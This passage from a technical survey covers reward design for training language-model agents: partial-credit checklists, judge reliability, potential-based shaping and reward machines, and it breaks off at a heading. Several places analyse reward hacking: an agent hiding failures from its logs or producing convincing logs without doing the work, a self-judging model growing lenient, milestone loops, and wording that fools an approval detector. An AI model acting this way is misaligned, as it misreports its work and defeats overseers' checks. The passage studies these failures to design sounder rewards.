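| Does nothing, so both extra items pass | 0 | 0 |
| Five steps, both extra items | 0 | 0.83 |
| Six steps, one extra item | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Six steps, neither extra item | 0 | 0.70 |
| Everything | 1 | 1 |

Under Gandhi and colleagues' rule, non-critical items can only lower the score, so an agent that does nothing earns no credit for leaving the other sheets untouched. But the penalty at one parent can't exceed 0.3. An agent that finishes all six steps but spoils the other sheets and the formatting therefore scores 0.70, slightly more than an agent that finishes four steps and spoils nothing (0.67).

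### Uncertain verdicts and missing evidence

A model that judges items makes errors, and asking it several times can remove some of them. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to follow instructions with several requirements, such as writing three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". The judge gives several separate yes/no verdicts on each item, and the item passes if the share of yes verdicts reaches a threshold. The reward is 1 if every item passes, and otherwise a constant times the fraction that passed. The model writes a single reply instead of acting over many turns, but the same scoring would work for a rollout.

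GPT-OSS-20B, one of the team's judges, wrongly approved 28% of unmet items and wrongly rejected 13% of met ones. In a later experiment, the team collected three verdicts per item and approved the item only if at least 75% were yes, which meant all three. If repeated verdicts were independent, this would cut wrong approvals to 2% but raise wrong rejections to 33%. With eight verdicts, six yes verdicts are enough, and the two error rates would be about 1% and 7%. But a judge that misunderstands an item will often make the same mistake every time. When the team moved from three verdicts to eight, the trained model's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, rose only from 76.3% to 77.0%.

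Those two runs used a model that judged its own replies. Without safeguards, such a model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps, because training could raise the reward by making the model's verdicts more lenient. Dash and colleagues countered this with labelled examples and a penalty for yes verdicts on failed replies.

Averaging K checklist items with independent errors limits the variance of the reward to 1/(4K), but it also gives credit to incomplete replies. One study, which used a separate judge, compared checklists with a single verdict on the whole reply. The checklist did better with the weaker judge, GPT-OSS-20B (84.2% against 80.8%), and about the same with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B (85.0% against 85.6%).

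*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that converting graded scores to pass or fail produces many ties, and tied rollouts get the same advantage. Raw scores avoid ties but can give items unequal influence. If the judge's score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when the dates are right, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when the formula is right, the dates count four times as much as the formula under equal weights.

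Sometimes the judge has no evidence for an item. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) describes an evaluation method in which a judge reads the log of a rollout and marks each item yes, no or abstain. Items marked abstain are excluded from the denominator. If the log shows that three workbook steps succeeded and one failed, but has no evidence about the other two, the score is 3/4, and the method separately reports that the evidence covered four of the six items.

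Counting every abstention as a no would have widened the gap between the average scores of passing and failing rollouts from 0.338 to 0.445, but Qin and colleagues rejected this because it treats missing evidence as failure. Their rule leaves abstentions out of the score, so an agent in training could raise its score by hiding failures. An agent with three successes and three visible failures scores 0.50, but if it hides two of the failures, it scores 0.75. Qin and colleagues warn that an agent trained on such a checklist could learn to produce convincing logs without doing the work.

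The reward also includes the result of the task's official test as an extra item, so a rollout that passes all nine items in the log but fails the test scores 9/10 instead of 9/9.

### Do the scores agree with human graders?

Judges agree closely with people on yes/no items and on complete success, and less closely on degrees of progress. For *Odysseys*, a benchmark of 200 long web tasks, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) had people rate the checklist items for 120 rollouts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their judge reached 0.788 on single items and 0.849 on whether every item passed, while a judge that gave one verdict on the whole rollout reached 0.508. Like OpenComputer's audit, this one doesn't test whether the items cover the task. Jang, Jang and colleagues rely on this audit for their own benchmark, which uses the same judge model. For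 *Mind2Web 2*, human evaluators found the judges correct 99% of the time.

Gandhi and colleagues tested partial scores more directly. Annotators made attempts at 30 PowerPoint tasks with four intended levels of completion, and these attempts were scored with the rubrics. The scores fell in the expected range for all attempts with no progress and 89% of perfect ones, but for only 44% of those with some progress and 62% of those with significant progress. The scores still ordered the attempts well overall, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Some rubrics were repaired afterwards, so the final ones are probably a little better.

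Qin and colleagues had annotators compare rollouts on the same task. The annotators' preferences matched the checklist score in 73.0% of pairs and a judge's single overall score in 61.3%. But the annotators agreed only moderately with each other about overall progress, and they gave officially failed rollouts an average of 7.9 out of 10, against 8.9 for successful ones. They saw only the logs, which don't always show when the saved file is wrong.

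### When partial credit favours a policy that never succeeds

Suppose a task has ten checks. A cautious policy always passes eight of them and never finishes the task. A bold policy passes all ten 60% of the time and two otherwise. If the reward is the fraction of checks passed, the cautious policy earns 0.8 on average and the bold one earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Suppose also that a policy in training acts cautiously in half its rollouts and boldly in the rest. A typical group of ten has five cautious rollouts at 0.8, three bold successes at 1 and two bold failures at 0.2, with a mean of 0.74. In total, the cautious rollouts are 0.30 above the mean and the bold ones are 0.30 below it, so training pushes the policy towards caution.

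A bonus b for full success raises the bold policy's average to 0.68 + 0.6b, which exceeds the cautious policy's 0.8 only if b is greater than 0.2. In general, the bonus must exceed the cautious policy's lead in average fraction divided by the bold policy's lead in success rate, which here is 0.12/0.6 = 0.2. When two policies have nearly the same success rate, the required bonus can be very large.

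Several published rewards amount to a fraction plus a bonus once one ignores their overall scale, which GRPO removes anyway. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) adds half the fraction of points to half the success score, which is equivalent to b = 1. In a worked example in *ProCredit*, success earns 1 plus half the fraction, equivalent to b = 2. Hu and colleagues' success reward plus a quarter of the progress score is equivalent to b = 4. For Dash and colleagues' reward, b is 1/β − 1, so the bold policy wins only if β is below 0.83. Now let the bold policy's success rate vary:

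| Reward | Equivalent b | Success rate at which the bold policy overtakes the cautious one |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fraction | 0 | 75% |
| *TheAgentCompany* | 1 | 33% |
| *ProCredit* example | 2 | 21% |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 | 12.5% |

All four rewards score every successful rollout above every failed one, even the plain fraction, which gives a success 1 and a failure at most 0.9. But training raises the average reward, so the gaps between scores matter as well as their order. *Terminal-RSI* revised its reward so that every failure scores below 1 and every success at least 1, and states that maximising this reward is still not equivalent to maximising the probability of success. If the model can learn a policy that always succeeds, that policy maximises both, because it gets the full fraction and the full bonus. Otherwise, the two goals can conflict.

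In Gandhi and colleagues' results on 30 hard PowerPoint tasks, the agent with the higher average score succeeded less often. An agent that edited files through code averaged 0.61 and succeeded on 30% of tasks, while the same model working through the screen averaged 0.48 and succeeded on 35%. A bonus for success, added to the score, would have to exceed 2.6 to put the screen agent ahead. The difference in success is only one or two tasks, so it may be chance.

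*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tested a similar choice by training a policy to produce outputs that satisfied two constraints. When the policy started out much more likely to satisfy one constraint than the other, a reward of 0.5 for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while a reward only for satisfying both could lead it to learn both. When it started out about equally likely to satisfy each constraint, both rewards tended to work well. Rewarding only full success depends on the untrained policy sometimes achieving it, which often doesn't happen on long agent tasks.

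## Which intermediate rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

A large enough bonus for success stops partial credit from favouring a policy that never finishes the task, but developers don't know in advance how large it must be. They can avoid this problem without tuning by rewarding each rise in a progress score and taking that credit back when the score falls or the rollout ends. This helps less than they might expect when they train on whole rollouts, because the credits and deductions cancel before the policy is updated.

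### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning a reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

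The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the problem with a row of four positions and a goal at the end. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If a designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. An agent that steps forward and back therefore gains 1 point each time, and with unlimited moves it can earn more by repeating this than by finishing.

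A language-model agent could do the same in a simulated kitchen. Suppose it must put an apple in the fridge, with three milestones: pick up the apple, open the fridge, and put the apple inside. Each milestone earns 1/3 every time it happens, and success earns 1 more, so an agent that completes the task by reaching each milestone once earns 2. An agent that picks up and drops the apple seven times earns 7/3, or about 2.33, without touching the fridge.

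Rewarding each milestone only once would stop the loop, but it would not help with the cautious policy, which collects the early milestones and never finishes.

### Rewarding changes in a potential function

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids both problems. The developer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number, usually a rough measure of how close that state is to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

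$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each turn of delay. With γ = 1, a late reward counts as much as an early one.

In the kitchen, let Φ be the number of milestones the agent currently meets, divided by three, and let it drop to 0 when the rollout ends for any reason. With γ = 1, three rollouts score as follows, including the reward of 1 for success:

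| Rollout | Bonus for each milestone | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up the apple, opens the fridge, puts the apple inside | 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1 = 2 | 1/3 + 1/3 − 2/3 + 1 = 1 |
| Picks up and drops the apple seven times | 7/3 = 2.33 | 7 × (1/3 − 1/3) = 0 |
| Picks up the apple, opens the fridge, looks around until the turns run out | 2/3 | 1/3 + 1/3 − 2/3 = 0 |

The totals in the last column equal the outcome reward. This happens in every rollout, and the proof takes one line. If a rollout passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$ with ordinary rewards $r_0, \dots, r_{N-1}$, and U is its ordinary discounted return, then the return with shaping is

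$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = U + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The turn that reaches s₁ adds γΦ(s₁). The next turn subtracts Φ(s₁), which is discounted by one turn to γΦ(s₁), so the two terms cancel. The same happens for every state in between, leaving only the first and last potentials. If the last potential is zero, shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from the return of every rollout that starts in s₀, whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

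The proof doesn't require Φ to measure progress well. A developer could assign the potentials at random without changing the ranking of policies, although learning might be slower.

The result also applies to imperfect policies. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following some policy. Klassen notes that shaping lowers Q(s, a) by exactly Φ(s) for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. This matters for agents, which often can't learn a policy that always succeeds. When the reward was the fraction of checks passed, the cautious policy that always passes eight checks out of ten earned 0.8, and the bold one that succeeds 60% of the time earned 0.68. With that fraction as the potential and a reward of 1 for success, the cautious policy earns 0 and the bold one earns 0.6.

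Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added bonus may lead to a suboptimal policy in some environment, unless one assumes more about how that environment works. Such a bonus can still be safe in a particular task. In the kitchen, if the agent can learn to succeed every time, rewarding each milestone only once is safe, because no rollout can then earn more than a successful one.

*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) gives an exact test for a given task. At every point a rollout can reach, each action with the highest total of future intermediate rewards must also be one of the best actions for the final outcome. The paper also shows that intermediate rewards preserve the right choice if their totals misstate the value of each action by less than half the gap between the best action and the next best. For example, if the best action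 leads to success 60% of the time and the next best 50%, the error must be below 0.05. But a developer who could check this would already know which actions are best.

### Conditions on the potential

The cancellation depends on details that are easy to get wrong, most importantly what happens at the end of a rollout. In Klassen's row of positions, the goal has a potential of 9, which is harmless because every finished ride ends there and gains the same 9 points. But agents' rollouts end in many different states, so the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) can change which policy is best.

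*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for the first ending and 100 + 10γ for the second. The agent therefore prefers the first ending, despite its original reward of 0, whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.10.

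His solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state a rollout stops, even if it stops because of a turn limit. A rollout that passes through the same state and continues can use the state's ordinary potential. Setting only the last shaping reward to zero, as he had proposed earlier, isn't enough, because the potentials of the states just before the end can cause the same problem. Discounting doesn't reliably solve it either. With γ = 0.99 and a rollout of 40 turns, 67% of the final potential remains, and with γ = 1 all of it does.

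Many partial-progress rewards break this condition. If a developer rewards each change in the fraction of workbook steps completed but doesn't set the final potential to zero, the rewards add up to an ordinary checklist score, which isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Hu and colleagues also keep a non-zero final potential, so their progress score changes the objective.

The mistake also appears in a published proof. Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds a learned score to the reward for a chatbot's reply. He argues that the best policy stays the same because the score is a sum of potential differences over the reply's tokens. With γ = 1, that sum equals the potential of the finished reply minus the potential of the bare prompt. But the finished reply depends on the policy, so the first term differs between policies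 and can change which one is best.

Any bonus for finished replies fits this form if every unfinished reply has a potential of 0 and every finished reply has a potential equal to its bonus. Chu reports a win rate of 90.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following, against 84.3% for GRPO alone. The improvement, if real, could come from a better objective, so it isn't evidence that shaping with an unchanged objective helps.

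The discount in the shaping reward must also match the one in the return. Suppose the return uses γ = 0.95 but the developer rewards the undiscounted change in potential. Picking up the apple earns 1/3, and dropping it one turn later loses only 0.95/3, so the agent again gains from repeating the loop, by about 0.017 each time.

If the final potential is set to zero, the last turn of a successful rollout earns 1 for success but loses all the accumulated potential. When that potential exceeds 1, the turn that completes the task earns a negative reward. This doesn't change the best policy, but it may make it harder to learn. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) therefore caps its learned potential at 0.9, so that finishing always earns at least 0.1.

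A learned potential usually changes while the agent trains, because the developer keeps updating the model behind it. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives if each state keeps the potential it had when the agent arrived there. The shaping reward becomes

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

where t is the time of arrival in s and t′ the time of arrival in s′. The middle terms then cancel as before. Devlin and Kudenko tested the result with random potentials that never settled.

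The score added when the agent enters a state must match the score subtracted when it leaves. This can fail when a language model supplies the potential, because the model can score the same state differently on two occasions. Suppose it gives "holding the apple" 0.5 when the agent arrives in that state and 0.3 when the agent leaves it. Using both scores leaves the agent with an extra 0.2 that it did nothing to earn. Storing the first score and using it both times prevents this. For the same reason, all rollouts in a GRPO group should share one score for their common starting state.

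A further condition is that the potential must not depend on the action the agent is about to take. It may depend on everything that happened before. In one of Ng and colleagues' examples, an agent must collect numbered flags in a fixed order, and the state includes the flags it already has. A language-model agent sees a growing transcript instead of the complete state of its environment, and Wu and colleagues prove the result for potentials that depend on the whole history h before turn t:

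$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(h,a) = \beta^{H-t}\,Q_{\text{outcome}}(h,a) - \Phi_t(h)$$

Here H is the last turn and β is the discount factor. The outcome reward is multiplied by a power of β because it arrives H − t turns later. The potential is the same for every action, so subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

The argument also applies to state checks that the agent can't see. The workbook may have hidden errors, so the same transcript can correspond to different potentials. Their average depends only on what has already happened, so it shifts the value of every next action equally.

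Developers can also convert an existing bonus into this form. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) do this in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* for intrinsic rewards, which encourage an agent to explore, such as a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. In two small grid environments, the conversion stopped the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could also speed up training.

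### Shaping as a first guess

If shaping doesn't change which policy is best, it can only help an agent find that policy sooner. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) explains how this works for Q-learning, an older method in which the agent keeps a table of estimates of Q(s, a) for every state and action and corrects one estimate after each move. He compares an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but whose estimates start higher by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, the two agents make identical corrections throughout learning.

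The agent's first attempt at picking up the apple shows why, assuming γ = 1. With shaping and all its estimates starting at 0, the agent receives a reward of 1/3 and moves into a state it values at 0, so it corrects its estimate for picking up the apple towards 1/3. Without shaping, but with its estimates starting at Φ, it receives 0 and moves into a state it values at 1/3, so it makes the same correction.

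Shaping therefore amounts to a first guess about how valuable each state is, and experience gradually replaces the guess. The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. If the developer knew it, every state would have a value of zero after shaping, which Klassen notes would make learning easy. For the flags, Ng and colleagues use a rough estimate of this value:

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t$$

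Here n is how many of the five subgoals the agent has reached, and t is the estimated number of steps from the start to the final goal. With t = 20, the potential rises from −18 at the start to −2 when only the last subgoal remains.

A poor guess can slow the agent down. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that estimates that start below their true values can make the time to find a goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In environments without randomness, estimates that start too high keep that time polynomial, because the agent keeps trying actions until it learns they are worth less than estimated.

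The equivalence between potential-based shaping and setting initial value estimates requires the agent to choose actions by comparing its estimates for the actions available in a state, as nearly all Q-learning agents do. Devlin and Kudenko show that the equivalence fails when the potential changes during training, because initial estimates can't reflect later changes to it. It also doesn't apply to language-model agents trained with GRPO, which has no estimates of state values to initialize.

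### What cancels when training scores whole rollouts

To see what remains for such an agent, take γ = 1 and a final potential of zero. Let $s_t$ be the state before the agent acts at turn t, and $G_t$ the ordinary return-to-go from that turn. With shaping, it becomes

$$G'_t = \sum_{k=t}^{N-1}\big(r_k+\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big) = G_t - \Phi(s_t)$$

At the first turn, this is the total reward minus Φ(s₀). All rollouts in a GRPO group start from the same state, so subtracting the group's mean removes Φ(s₀) and leaves every advantage the same as without shaping. Counting completed steps gave the eight failed workbook rollouts different advantages. If the fraction of completed steps is used as a potential instead, all eight rollouts total 0, so their advantages are all 0 and the group again provides no training signal.

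Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) encountered the same cancellation in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping*. After each rollout, they give the policy a written guide to the task and measure the probability it now assigns to each token it wrote. They centre these scores so that they sum to zero within each turn. As they note, summing a rollout's rewards in the standard way still ranks rollouts by outcome but erases the new signal.

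Training each turn on its own return-to-go doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose two failed rollouts are in the same state, with two of the six workbook steps done. One agent then completes the third step, and the other deletes a column it needed. Both turns receive 0 − 2/6, or −1/3, because the shaping term depends only on the state before the action and so doesn't reflect whether the action helped. With discounting, the result is still the ordinary return-to-go minus Φ(s_t), provided the discounts match and the final potential is zero.

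A quantity that depends only on the state before the action is a baseline, and a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. Training multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability by its weight. Averaged over the actions the policy might take in a state, the baseline's contribution is

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\,\Phi(s) = \Phi(s)\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1.

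A baseline can still make individual updates less noisy if it is close to the current policy's expected return from that state. Measures of progress are often far from that value. Suppose an agent has finished five of the six steps but succeeds from there only 5% of the time. Without shaping, the weight on its next action is 1 in 5% of cases and 0 otherwise, so its average square is 0.05. With a potential of 5/6 as the baseline, the average square is 0.66, about thirteen times as large. Using the true chance of success as the baseline would give 0.0475, only slightly less than with no baseline.

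The noise shows up in groups where every rollout failed. If the algorithm compares each turn with the same turn in other rollouts, shaping produces nonzero advantages that carry no information about the actions. Suppose one failed rollout has finished four of six steps by turn 20 and another has finished one. Their returns-to-go are −4/6 and −1/6, with a mean of −5/12. Before any division by the standard deviation, the rollout that is ahead gets an advantage of −0.25 and the one behind gets +0.25. Training therefore discourages whatever the agent did at that turn in the rollout that was ahead. These effects average out over many samples, but the advantages in a single group of failed rollouts are only noise.

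The same cancellation would affect the score for reaching new situations that Yang, Cai and colleagues use in groups where every rollout fails. If that score were converted into a potential with a final value of zero, it would add the same total to every rollout in the group, so the group would again provide no training signal.

### Two ways to keep a signal

Partial credit can therefore affect training on whole rollouts only if the developer either changes the objective or credits an action with what happens over a shorter span. A failed kitchen rollout shows the difference:

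| Turn | Φ before the turn | Change in Φ during the turn | Return-to-go, final potential 0 | Return-to-go, final potential kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the apple | 0 | +1/3 | 0 | +2/3 |
| Drops it | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | +1/3 |
| Picks it up again | 0 | +1/3 | 0 | +2/3 |
| Opens the fridge | 1/3 | +1/3 | −1/3 | +1/3 |
| Looks around, and the turns run out | 2/3 | −2/3 | −2/3 | 0 |

Keeping the final potential changes the objective. The whole rollout then earns 2/3, so it outranks a failed rollout that ended with the apple on the table. But this doesn't improve credit within the rollout. Dropping the apple and opening the fridge both receive +1/3, because both turns began with a potential of 1/3 and the rollout ended at 2/3.

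Only the change during each turn distinguishes the two actions, but its value for the last turn is misleading. The agent loses 2/3 for looking around on that turn, and it would have lost the same amount for a useful action if the turns had run out then, because the deduction that preserves the best policy falls on whichever turn comes last.

A learned value model, as in PPO, offers a more principled way to give credit over a short span. It predicts the return V(s) from each state, and the credit for a single turn is

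$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the value model initially predicts 0 everywhere, the credit for an action with shaping is $r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, so an action that makes progress gets credit immediately, even in a rollout that fails. Hu and colleagues found PPO weak in this situation.

The extra credit disappears as the value model learns from the shaped rewards. Its predictions approach V(s) − Φ(s), so the potentials cancel in the formula and the credit is the same as without shaping. If every rollout still fails by then, the model predicts −Φ(s) and each turn's credit is 0. This is Wiewiora's result in another form, since a first guess helps only until experience replaces it. Shaping therefore has to lead the agent to some successes before the extra credit disappears.

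Many algorithms mix short and long spans when assigning credit, and the effect of shaping shrinks as the span grows. If the value model predicts 0 and no outcome reward arrives in the next n turns, a turn's credit over that span is the change in potential, Φ(s_{t+n}) − Φ(s_t). Once the span reaches the end of the rollout, the first term is zero and only the baseline, −Φ(s_t), remains. Müller and Kudenko report that shaping made learning more efficient in simulated robot tasks, where their agent learned from individual stored moves instead of whole-rollout totals.

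Without a value model, a developer can use each turn's change in potential as that turn's credit, but this makes the agent short-sighted. For example, the agent may have to delete a finished table of totals and rebuild it later to repair the workbook's formula. Deleting the table lowers the potential by 1/6, and that turn's credit doesn't reflect the better result that follows.

Wu and colleagues measured this effect in a small task whose best policy they could compute exactly. The agent has to identify a hidden target, and before answering it can query tools that return uncertain evidence, with a penalty for each query. Models trained on the outcome reward came closest to the best policy. Models trained on the immediate gain in certainty, minus the query penalty, came closest to a greedy rule that values each query only for its immediate benefit. A third group, trained on the outcome reward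 plus a potential-based signal with small disturbances that cancelled over the rollout, also stayed close to the best policy.

They then varied how much later progress counted towards an action's credit, from 0 (only the immediate change counts) to 1 (all later progress counts in full). The models' choices switched from mostly greedy to mostly optimal between 0.50 and 0.70. Between 0.90 and 0.95, the reward stopped favouring a wrong action at any test point, and higher values hardly changed the results. The contrast between outcome rewards and immediate rewards also appeared in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model that read the tools' descriptions in plain English.

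These tasks were short and artificial, with hand-written scoring rules, so we can't infer from the numbers how far credit must reach in an 80-turn software repair. But it follows from the algebra that shorter spans give more information about each action and weaken the link between that information and final success.

Zhang and colleagues chose the short span. Their token scores cancel out of the rollout's total, but they also use each score to adjust the size of that token's update. They report consistent gains on three interactive benchmarks, but state that guaranteeing an unchanged best policy would require a fixed potential function, which their scores don't provide. The extra signal might therefore change which policy training favours, and only experiments can show whether that helps.

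## How are tasks with ordered stages turned into rewards?

In some tasks, success depends on the order of the agent's actions. Suppose an agent has to buy a printer from a web shop for its company. Before ordering, it must either find the printer on the company's list of approved models or request and receive the manager's approval. The shop's confirmation page looks the same whether or not the agent did this first, so checking that page can't distinguish a correct purchase from a forbidden one.

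### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe such tasks with a finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment. The machine has a fixed set of states, including a starting state and usually some that end the rollout. At every step, a detector reports which events from a fixed list have just happened, such as "the manager approved the request". The current machine state and the events together determine the next state and the reward. A machine for the printer needs three states and two endings:

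| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Printer found on the approved list | Cleared | 0 |
| Start | Request sent to the manager | Waiting | 0 |
| Waiting | Manager approves | Cleared | 0 |
| Waiting | Printer found on the approved list | Cleared | 0 |
| Cleared | Order placed | Bought (end) | 1 |
| Start or Waiting | Order placed | Rule broken (end) | 0 |

Any other event leaves the machine where it is and earns 0.

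Reinforcement learning normally assumes the reward depends only on the current situation and the action. The printer task breaks this assumption, because the same click on the same order page earns 1 or 0 depending on what happened many turns earlier. An agent that kept a single value estimate for that page would average the two cases. If the agent's situation includes both the page and the machine state, "order page, Cleared" and "order page, Start" get separate estimates, and the reward again depends only on the current situation and the action. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that any algorithm guaranteed to find the best policy in ordinary tasks will also find it for these combined situations.

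A language-model agent usually has the manager's reply in its transcript, so it could work out the stage from that. In a long rollout, though, the reply may fall outside the text the model can still read. A line in the prompt giving the machine state would then restore the missing information.

Reward machines can express sequences, alternatives, loops and prohibitions, but they can't count without limit. For example, a machine can require three price quotes by using one state for each, but it can't require an agent to send as many refunds as there were complaints. The number of states also grows quickly when stages can happen in any order. Fetching coffee and mail in either order takes four states (neither, only coffee, only mail, both), and the six workbook steps in any order would take 64.

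### A potential computed from the machine

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if the potential is zero wherever a rollout ends, but a developer still has to find a useful potential. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute one by treating the machine as a small task in which the agent can trigger any event at will, then working backwards from the reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, Cleared is worth 1 because one event earns the reward. Waiting and Start are each worth 0.9 because they need two events. From Start, the shortest route is to find the printer on the list and then order.

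Their potential is minus this value. Using the value itself would be closer to the ideal potential of Ng and colleagues, the true value of each state under the best policy. For the printer, the two choices give these rewards, including the 1 for success:

| What happens in one turn | Potential = value | Potential = minus value |
|---|---|---|
| No event, in Start or Waiting | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| No event, in Cleared | −0.10 | +0.10 |
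| Request sent, from Start to Waiting | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| Purchase cleared by either route | 0 | 0 |
| Order placed after clearing | 0 | 2 |
| Order placed without clearing | −0.90 | +0.90 |

Both columns lead to the same best policy, but they are very different to learn from. With the value as potential, every useful step on the shortest route earns 0 and anything else is penalized. With the minus sign, an agent earns 0.09 a turn for idling and 0.90 for breaking the rule. Toro Icarte and colleagues chose the minus sign so that waiting in a later stage earns more than waiting in an earlier one (0.10 against 0.09). They acknowledge that bad endings also earn a bonus, because the theorem requires the same potential at every ending.

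In their experiments, this shaping helped Q-learning in two small grid worlds. But it lowered every method's scores in a simulation where one network learned ten tasks, each requiring the agent to touch moving coloured balls in a given order.

Another weakness of either sign is that the values count the events still needed but don't reflect how hard each one is to bring about. Sending the manager a request earns the same as doing nothing, because Start and Waiting have the same value. This is true even when few printers are on the approved list and the request is the sensible first move. This may slow learning, although the best policy stays the same.

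### Learning from one step under every machine state

Because the developer knows the whole machine, the agent can learn several things from a single step. Suppose the agent is in Start and clicks "Place order", which breaks the rule and earns 0. Under the machine's rules, the same click would have earned 0 from Waiting and 1 from Cleared. Toro Icarte and colleagues add all three versions to the agent's training data, so the agent also learns from the forbidden click that ordering after clearance completes the task. They prove that Q-learning with this extra data still finds the best policy.

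They tested the method on a simulated running robot that earned a reward for each lap between two points. With the extra data, the robot averaged nine laps within the time limit. The same algorithm without the extra data did no better than random movement, even after 30 million steps. The method was much less reliable in a second task, where the robot had to pass four points on the way to a fifth and earned the main reward only at the fifth. Relabelled steps help when an agent accidentally does something useful for another stage, and this robot rarely did. The printer task would also lose this benefit if the shop itself refused orders without clearance, because no click made in Start could then complete a purchase.

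Extra data also takes time to process. In a grid world modelled on the game Minecraft, with ten tasks learned together, the average run took 49 minutes instead of 1.3 minutes.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also tried training a separate small policy for each transition, with a bonus for completing it. These policies learned fastest at first but often ended up behaving worse, because each one was trained only to finish its own stage. In the lap task, the robot reached each turning point at full speed and overshot it, which limited it to about six laps. The separate policies did best in the five-point task, where finishing each stage quickly was nearly the best way to finish the whole task.

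Developers can't transfer the relabelling directly to agents trained with GRPO, because GRPO learns from rollouts just sampled from the current policy, while Q-learning can learn from situations its current policy never encountered. A relabelled step would also need a matching transcript. To teach a language model what happens when it orders from Cleared, a developer would have to insert into it an approval that the manager never gave.

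### Writing the machine and detecting its events

Someone still has to write the machine, but a language model can produce a first draft. Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024) used GPT models for this in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*. In their driving example, a car must reach an intersection and turn right when the light is green and no car or pedestrian is in the way. The researchers prompted the model to act as an expert on American traffic rules and list the steps, then to match each step to a fixed list of events and actions, and finally to give the machine's states and transitions.

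The result is an automaton that accepts only the sequences of events that could earn a reward. The rewards themselves come from the environment, and the algorithm searches for the smallest reward machine that fits both the observed rewards and the automaton. If the agent earns a reward from a sequence that the automaton rejects, the algorithm adds that sequence to the prompt and asks the language model for a new automaton. After a fixed number of requests, learning continues without the language model.

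Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues report about 30% faster convergence in two case studies. Errors in the model's draft automaton did limited damage because the environment already supplied correct rewards, which could contradict the draft. A developer who used the draft itself as the reward would have no such correction. Even when the environment supplies correct rewards, they cannot contradict an automaton that accepts too many sequences, so that kind of error goes uncorrected.

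The method also assumes the events are already known at each step. Toro Icarte and colleagues make the same assumption and call it unrealistic for many real problems. They write that if a detector sometimes fails, it is unclear which state the machine should move to next.

Language-model agents often lack a reliable detector. Suppose the manager replies, "Fine by me if it's under 200." A script that searches for "fine" will count this as approval even if the printer costs 250. After a false detection, the machine stays in Cleared for the rest of the rollout. If a detector wrongly reports approval on 1% of turns, and its errors are independent, the machine will be wrongly in Cleared after 40 turns in about a third of rollouts. If the detector misses a real approval, a correct order counts as a broken rule. Training would make false detections more common, because the agent earns a reward for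 whatever wording triggers them.

A purchasing system that records approvals in a database would solve this for the printer. When a task's output is a set of files, the developer can inspect the files after each turn instead of detecting events.

### Tev's hidden world

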